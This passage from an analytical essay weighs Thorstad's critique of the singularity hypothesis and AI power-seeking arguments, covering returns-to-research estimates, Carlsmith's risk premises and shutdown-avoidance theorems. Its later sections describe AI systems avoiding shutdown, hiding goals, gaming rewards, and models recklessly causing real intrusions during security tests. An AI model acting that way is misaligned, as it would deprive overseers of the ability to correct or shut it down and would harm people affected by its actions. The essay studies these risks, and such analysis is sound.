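His case therefore rests on intelligence growing slowly relative to hardware. If each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, then each unit of intelligence takes 14 percent more effort than the last, and growth soon becomes very slow. But whether to count intelligence in fixed amounts or in doublings is an arbitrary choice of scale, as it is with chess ratings. Self-improvement depends on how much additional research the better systems can do.

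### *Rebooting the Singularity*

In July 2025 the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, published *Rebooting the Singularity*, a direct reply to Thorstad and other recent sceptics. Davidson had earlier given Thorstad comments on a draft of Thorstad's article.

The reply distinguishes a strong singularity hypothesis, which depends on demanding growth assumptions, from a weak one, which assumes much less. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson argue that the weak version is considerably better supported, faces weaker objections, and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. The last claim is plausible because if AI became somewhat better than people at research, hacking and persuasion within a year or two, people would have little time to learn how to control it, whether or not it later improved another thousandfold. The abstract of an academic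 talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly bring changes that matter for safety in a short time.

Thorstad regards a retreat to a weak hypothesis as backpedalling, but his article also gives a more substantial answer. If powerful AI emerges more slowly, rival developers have more time to compete with the leader and everyone else has more time to react. Less powerful systems would also be less able to cause a catastrophe. Harris drew a related distinction on the forum between AI that can do most economically useful work and AI that can overpower all humans. How worrying the weak hypothesis is therefore depends on how quickly AI gains dangerous abilities, which cannot be inferred from a growth rate alone.

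For the strong version, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson use a semi-endogenous growth model, a kind of economic model in which ideas become harder to find. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the standard equation:

$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the efficiency of AI software, $\dot{A}$ is its rate of change, $L$ is the amount of research labour and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$, which is at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers $C$. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers, so $L = CA$. Substituting this and dividing by $A$ gives a percentage growth rate of

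$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta C^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta},$$

which rises as the software improves if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$.

The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is the returns parameter $r$, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If $r$ is above 1, each doubling of efficiency makes the next one come sooner and progress accelerates, while if $r$ is below 1, progress slows down. Because $r$ compares doublings of efficiency with doublings of effort, estimating it doesn't require choosing a unit of intelligence.

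The chip industry needed about four doublings of research effort to achieve its 21 or so doublings of capacity up to 2014, so $r$ was roughly 5. Returns were therefore well above the threshold even in Thorstad's leading example of falling research productivity. This does not establish whether they are above it for AI software, where good ideas may be running out at a different rate.

Jaime Sevilla, of the research group Epoch AI, had used a growth model of this kind against Thorstad in May 2024. Thorstad replied that he could leave questions about the economy to economists. That reply does not work against an estimate of $r$ for AI software, because it is an estimate of technological progress in AI itself.

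### Estimates of the returns to AI research

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) collects several published estimates of $r$ and adds one. The last column of the table shows what each central estimate would imply if AI did all the research on fixed hardware, no work was duplicated, and the first doubling of efficiency took six months.

| Software | Central estimate of $r$ | Range | Time for a thousandfold gain in efficiency |
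|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | about 10 years |
| AI systems, Tadepalli's own estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | about 4 years |
| Computer vision, two estimates | 1.2 and 1.26 | 0.4–3.6 and 0.73–2.09 | about 3 years |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | under 2 years |

Most of the ranges for $r$ include 1, so the data do not show whether an explosion would occur. But over ten doublings, whether $r$ exceeds 1 matters less than the mathematics suggests. With $r$ at 0.83, growth steadily slows, but efficiency still rises a thousandfold in a decade. This helps the weak hypothesis, since change can be large and fast without accelerating growth.

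Two reservations favour Thorstad. The first is that a thousandfold gain in efficiency lets the same computers run a thousand times as many AI researchers, without necessarily making them smarter. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and regards it as a lower bound, because AI could also work on raising its own intelligence. The second is that every estimate of $r$ is an average over some past period, and $r$ could fall below 1 long before the tenth doubling if the easy ideas run out.

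The estimates are also fragile. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that *Rebooting the Singularity* gave an $r$ of 1.51 for software that solves linear programming problems, while the table in the 2024 study it cited, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, seemed to give 1.077. The commenter also found a lower bound of 0.082 that should have been 0.82. Kirk-Giannini corrected the misplaced decimal point. He explained that he had meant to use the study's simpler "naive" estimates, which depend less on the choice of statistical model, and found another figure he had taken from the wrong column. Under the assumptions behind the table above, an $r$ of 1.51 would produce a thousandfold gain in a little over two years, and an $r$ of 1.077 would do so in about four.

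The same commenter rejected the assumption that doubling effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers, because human researchers bring different ideas and training, while copies of one AI are identical. Kirk-Giannini replied with the example of Ava, an imaginary researcher at a leading laboratory. Copies of Ava could retrain and work on different problems, whereas a company that keeps hiring people must hire less and less talented ones. The commenter granted that a few Avas would help in proportion to their number, but thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all of Ava's blind spots.

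Neither side had measured how well many copies of one AI do research together. If they worked together less efficiently, so that each doubling of effective compute added only 0.8 of a doubling in useful research, $r$ would have to exceed 1.25 for progress to accelerate. The central estimate for language models would still be well above that threshold, but Tadepalli's would not exceed it.

### Newer models of when an explosion occurs

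Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, thinks the standard model has a deeper problem, which is that it treats quantity as a substitute for quality. This implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of computing power yields on those tasks.

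In Tadepalli's model, an intelligence explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress, as in Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. But the share of tasks that need humans can shrink, and Tadepalli works out how fast it must shrink for an explosion to occur. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks with no additional AI labour.

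He estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, where the threshold is 1. When he drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the draws. In another 37 percent, only the efficiency return was below 1. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect noisy historical data.

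The capability figure is less reliable than its size suggests. Tadepalli derives it from METR's time horizons by assuming that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work, which is doubtful given METR's own cautions about the measure. The model also leaves out the computing power needed to train new systems and run experiments, which could hold up progress even if AI did all the thinking.

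Ord's objection concerns what he calls the generation time, the time between one AI system and the successor it helps to build. In the version of Bostrom's model worked out above, intelligence rises from 1,000 to 2,000 times its starting level in about nine hours. Such equations treat improvement as continuous, but developers have to design, train and test each new system, which can take months.

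Ord proves that with a fixed generation time, growth can never reach infinity in a finite time, however large the improvements. Suppose that each generation adds the square of the current level. A system that starts at 1 goes to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. The doubling time keeps shrinking, yet every level is finite. Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, for example by halving with every generation. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers could shorten the generation time without limit, and he expects that a period of faster-than-exponential growth would probably end once they could shorten it no further.

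This is a strong argument against taking hyperbolic models literally, though Ord doubts that anyone working on them expects a real infinity. It is a weaker argument against the claim that intelligence could rise by orders of magnitude. If each generation in the example took six months, the system would improve more than a thousandfold in two years.

Tadepalli notes that AI companies already report faster research from using AI, but that each publishes different statistics and nobody has established which ones matter. Even a well-measured speedup, such as the one METR found at Anthropic, would not show that $r$ is above 1. A company that hands work from people to machines gets more research done whatever the value of $r$, and the boost could fade as the remaining problems get harder. To get evidence about $r$, researchers would have to compare the gains in software efficiency with the total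 research effort behind them, including that of the AI systems. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would by itself remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing the growth of time horizons would remove almost none.

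## Whether AI would seek catastrophic power, and how large the risk is

Fast growth in AI threatens humanity only if the resulting systems could cause a catastrophe and would act in ways that lead to one. The best-known argument that they could and would comes from Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and starts from the singularity hypothesis. They argue that an intelligence explosion would put one AI project ahead of all its rivals within months, or even hours. Its system would have what Bostrom calls cognitive superpowers, and could use them to become a "singleton", a single decision-maker in control of the world.

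The argument then depends on two premises about what such a system would want, both from Bostrom (2012). The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence can have almost any final goal, so a superintelligent machine need not care about people. Instrumental convergence holds that some means, most notably power, serve so many goals that agents with very different goals will seek them. An AI that wanted only to prove theorems would benefit from more computers, and would prove fewer theorems if somebody switched it off. If its goals left out human welfare, it might secure its computers and its survival at humanity's expense.

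### Danger without an explosion

Thorstad rejects the argument's first premise. A reader on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, objected that AI could become clever enough for the other two premises to apply without ever improving itself. Thorstad replied that his paper does not refute arguments of that kind, which need separate treatment. He claims only that they are harder to make, because their defenders must overcome three obstacles.

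People who defend high estimates of AI risk must show that AI could still take control of the world if it improved more slowly. They must also show that systems without superpowers could cause an existential catastrophe, which takes more than hacking banks or misfiring weapons. Thorstad notes the growing agreement that even someone who tried to kill everyone with every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short. Finally, they must explain why people should act now. If the danger is distant, today's safety research may not suit future AI, just as techniques for logic-based expert systems are of little use for deep learning. Later generations will also know more and have more money.

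The case for waiting has weakened most since Thorstad made it, because the systems whose time horizons now double in months are deep learning systems, which safety researchers already study. The other two hurdles remain, and Carlsmith has made the most detailed attempt to clear them.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. The report breaks the danger into six premises about what will happen by 2070. Open Philanthropy asked a dozen people, including Thorstad, to review it, and *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2021) lists their probabilities. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true, so multiplying the probabilities in a column gives the overall risk.

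| Premise | Carlsmith | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: people can build and afford AI that is powerful and pursues plans of its own | 65% | 75% |
| Incentives: they have strong reasons to build it | 80% | 20% |
| Alignment difficulty: AI with the intended goals is much harder to build than AI with unintended goals that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 0.1% |
| Power-seeking: some of these misaligned systems seek power over humans in high-impact ways | 65% | 30% |
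| Disempowerment: the problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe: this loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% |
| All six | about 5% | 0.00002% |

Carlsmith called his 5 percent estimate "highly-unstable" and subjective in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that introduced the report. In 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent. Thorstad's figure is about one in five million.

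Thorstad thought powerful AI was slightly more likely to be possible than Carlsmith did. Nearly all of the gap between their risk estimates comes from their figures for alignment difficulty and disempowerment. If Thorstad had used Carlsmith's 40 percent for each of these and kept his own figures for the rest, his estimate would have been about 0.7 percent, still well below Carlsmith's but high enough to justify a great deal of safety work.

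The other reviewers' estimates ranged from less than 0.001 percent to more than 77 percent. The highest came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who objected to the method. He argued that when an argument has many stages, a little too much doubt at each one multiplies into a very low total. He also thought that survival, rather than catastrophe, required many things to go right. The philosopher Ben Levinstein, who gave 12 percent, wanted more attention to the possibility that people hand power to AI voluntarily. This would make it easier to show that AI could gain power, since a system that people put in charge does not need to defeat them.

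### "Exaggerating the risks"

Thorstad explains his low estimate in Parts 6 to 8 of his blog series. He wants more positive argument for instrumental convergence than Carlsmith gives. Carlsmith argues that power would be useful to many kinds of AI, but Thorstad replies that an agent may not seek power even if it would be useful. He also finds little argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity by 2070.

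These objections explain why Thorstad was not persuaded, but they alone do not justify assigning a 0.1 percent probability to alignment being difficult. That figure requires positive reasons to think that building AI with the intended goals will be easy, or at least not much harder than building AI without them. His later papers give some such reasons but not the figure, in line with his practice of not stating credences in academic work.

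Thorstad draws three lessons from the series as a whole: published risk estimates can be too high by orders of magnitude, the evidence behind them is sometimes very slim, and concern tends to move towards risks that are hard to examine. He calls the last pattern "regression to the inscrutable". Parts 2 to 5 apply this kind of criticism to climate change, and Parts 9 to 17 apply it to biological risks (Thorstad 2024, *Blog update*).

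In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) wrote that most experts are "deeply skeptical" of Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that his evidence for this came from one group of researchers, a panel that one of them had convened, and one other paper. Thorstad had also cited a forecasting study in which skilled generalist forecasters lowered their median estimate from 0.1 to 0.01 percent, but he had not mentioned that the subject experts in the same study raised theirs from 0.7 to 1 percent.

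The first two lessons are sound, but thin evidence undermines a very low estimate as well as a high one. The third is less damaging than it seems, because people who investigate several risks and find the tractable ones small will be left worrying about the others, even if they reason well. The pattern is a reason to check the arguments for the remaining risks carefully, as Thorstad does in his papers on power-seeking.

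### Three claims about power

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence contains two different claims, and that the case for catastrophe needs a third:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these things.
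- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad uses money to illustrate the gaps. Money would help with many of his goals, and he hopes his employer will keep paying him, so the first two claims are true of him. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Even fewer people want to rule the world. He thinks this is partly because they expect to fail, but also because most find the prospect unappealing.

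The example shows that neither of the weaker claims implies the catastrophic one. But it depends on Thorstad having other values that outweigh the money, and whether AI would have such values is what is in dispute. The behavior of ordinary people is also limited evidence of how an agent would act if it had a realistic chance of controlling the world, since hardly any of them have had that chance.

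### A theorem about keeping options open

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI would seek power. The most influential theorem appears in a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their model, an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward for each state it visits. A number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 measures how much it cares about later rewards, and it always acts in the way that earns the most. Turner and colleagues define the power an agent has in state $s$ as

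$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

Power in this sense is an agent's ability to get whatever it turns out to want. Here $V^*_R$ is the largest total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent can obtain from $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for $s$ itself, because power concerns only the future. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

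Any reward function can be shuffled so that the same rewards go to different states. Suppose two moves lead into separate parts of the environment, and the first part offers a copy of every option in the second and perhaps more. According to the theorem, at least as many shuffles of the reward function favour the first move as favour the second.

A small example shows why. A very patient agent can settle permanently in one of four states. In one it is shut down, one is in a room on the left, and two are in a room on the right. The rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Each state gets the top reward in six of them, so the agent goes right in twelve cases, goes left in six and shuts down in six. It avoids shutdown in 18 of the 24 cases simply because three of the four states keep it running.

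Turner and colleagues infer from results like this that such agents would generally stop people from switching them off if they could. They also conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

Thorstad objects that the theorem does not show that an agent would try to disempower humanity. An agent can avoid shutdown without doing so, and the conjecture about resources comes with no extended argument. In the model's sense of power, an agent that wants to save whales seeks power when it puts itself in a better position to save them. Avoiding shutdown may be closer to disempowering humanity than he suggests, since an agent that resists shutdown has a reason to take away people's ability to shut it down. Thorstad accepts that this reason would be enough if the agent thought it had to disempower humanity completely to be safe, but the theorem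 does not show that it would think so.

### Dreamland and the old lady

Thorstad also argues that designers could easily remove the threat in the model by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave.

Suppose Dreamland has 97 states and the two rooms still have three between them. If all 100 rewards differ, the highest is in Dreamland in 97 percent of shuffles. The same reasoning that implied most agents would avoid shutdown now implies that most would enter Dreamland and stay there, leaving humanity alone.

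A defender of the theorem could accept this conclusion, but then the danger has a simple technical fix. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad finds this reply more plausible, but it gives up the method of counting states. If 97 ways of counting sheep matter no more to the agent than one shutdown state, we can infer little about whether the agent will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is only one state.

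His remaining objection is to the shuffling itself. An agent acts on the values it has, and what it would do with shuffled values matters only if it could easily have had them. Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady whom he could help across the street, rob, blackmail or murder, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to shuffle those values, 18 make a crime the best choice. Nobody would infer that he had a 75 percent chance of becoming a criminal, because his genes and upbringing did not assign his values at random, just as training does not assign an AI's values at random.

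This is the strongest of the three objections. The theorem still holds mathematically, but it loses most of its value as a forecast, which now depends on which values training is likely to produce. The objection does not show that training will produce good values. Unlike parents, who raise children much like themselves, AI developers are shaping a new kind of mind with methods they only partly understand.

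Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes a related criticism of an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares. Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into regions and show that an agent will drain resources from any region it is indifferent to if it can use them better elsewhere. Thorstad objects that this result concerns how an agent trades off the things it values, so it adds little to the case from instrumental convergence. The conclusion no longer follows if the agent cares about what happens in the region humans occupy.

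### Partial support from both sides

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what decision theory implies about an agent with randomly chosen desires. He concludes that we should not think such an agent more likely than not to promote its own survival, enhance its own cognition or acquire resources. He does find some bias towards keeping options open, preserving current desires and leaving less of the future to chance. Thorstad takes these results to support his view that one cannot derive dangerous power-seeking without substantive assumptions about the agent. He also cites Gallow's point that disempowering people might close off options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with.

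The support is only partial, because an AI that tries to keep its current goals and leave little to chance could still come into conflict with people who want to correct it. A critic on LessWrong also argued that Gallow's models contain nothing comparable to acquiring resources now to use later, which is what instrumental convergence is about.

Christian Tarsney, a philosopher who put the risk at 3.5 percent in his review of Carlsmith's report, partly defends instrumental convergence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it predicts much, because it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options would give it more power without knowing its goals. He finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

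That exception connects the two halves of Thorstad's case. An intelligence explosion is the most direct way for an AI to get a chance at near-absolute power, so his doubts about an explosion also weaken the argument that AI would seek it. If an AI could come close to absolute power more slowly, Tarsney's result would count against Thorstad.

### How misaligned would AI have to be?

The more common argument for dangerous motives is that training can go wrong. Developers may reward the wrong thing, as when an agent rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head. An AI may also learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. One agent learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests. Developers might not notice such goals, especially if the AI has a reason to hide them.

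Thorstad accepts that all this happens to some degree, but misalignment can be minor, as in an AI that values green tea slightly too much. A catastrophe requires an AI that gives far too little weight to the disempowerment of humanity, or that values something else so highly that it outweighs this. He thinks no known example comes close, and that many depend on very simple systems. In the 2024 paper he said theorists make a mistake he called the "wise fool problem", which is to imagine machines wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to grasp the reasons against doing so.

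Thorstad illustrated this with a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to test more drugs. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to suppose it was superintelligent and had this one aim, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone, its answer was no, on the grounds that its aim was to save lives and reduce suffering.

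GPT-4o's answer is good evidence against the literal-minded machine in Russell's story, but much weaker evidence about what a model would do in the middle of a long task with real tools. In the 2024 paper, Thorstad himself separates moral understanding from moral motivation, and the 2026 paper notes that a system that intended to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce its plans. A deceptive system would give the same answer as a well-meaning one.

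Later evidence about behaviour comes from *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), in which Anthropic examined cases where its models caused real intrusions during security tests they had been told were simulated. It judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. These models were far more capable than GPT-4o, so a model can understand what people want and still override it to finish a task. But Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, and recklessness in carrying out an assigned task is very different from seeking control over humanity. The incidents support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit less than they support Carlsmith's view that developers will deploy misaligned systems.

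In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR shares Thorstad's doubt that today's AI could cause a catastrophe, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities. That reason doesn't support his 0.1 percent figure for alignment difficulty, and it weakens as models become more capable.
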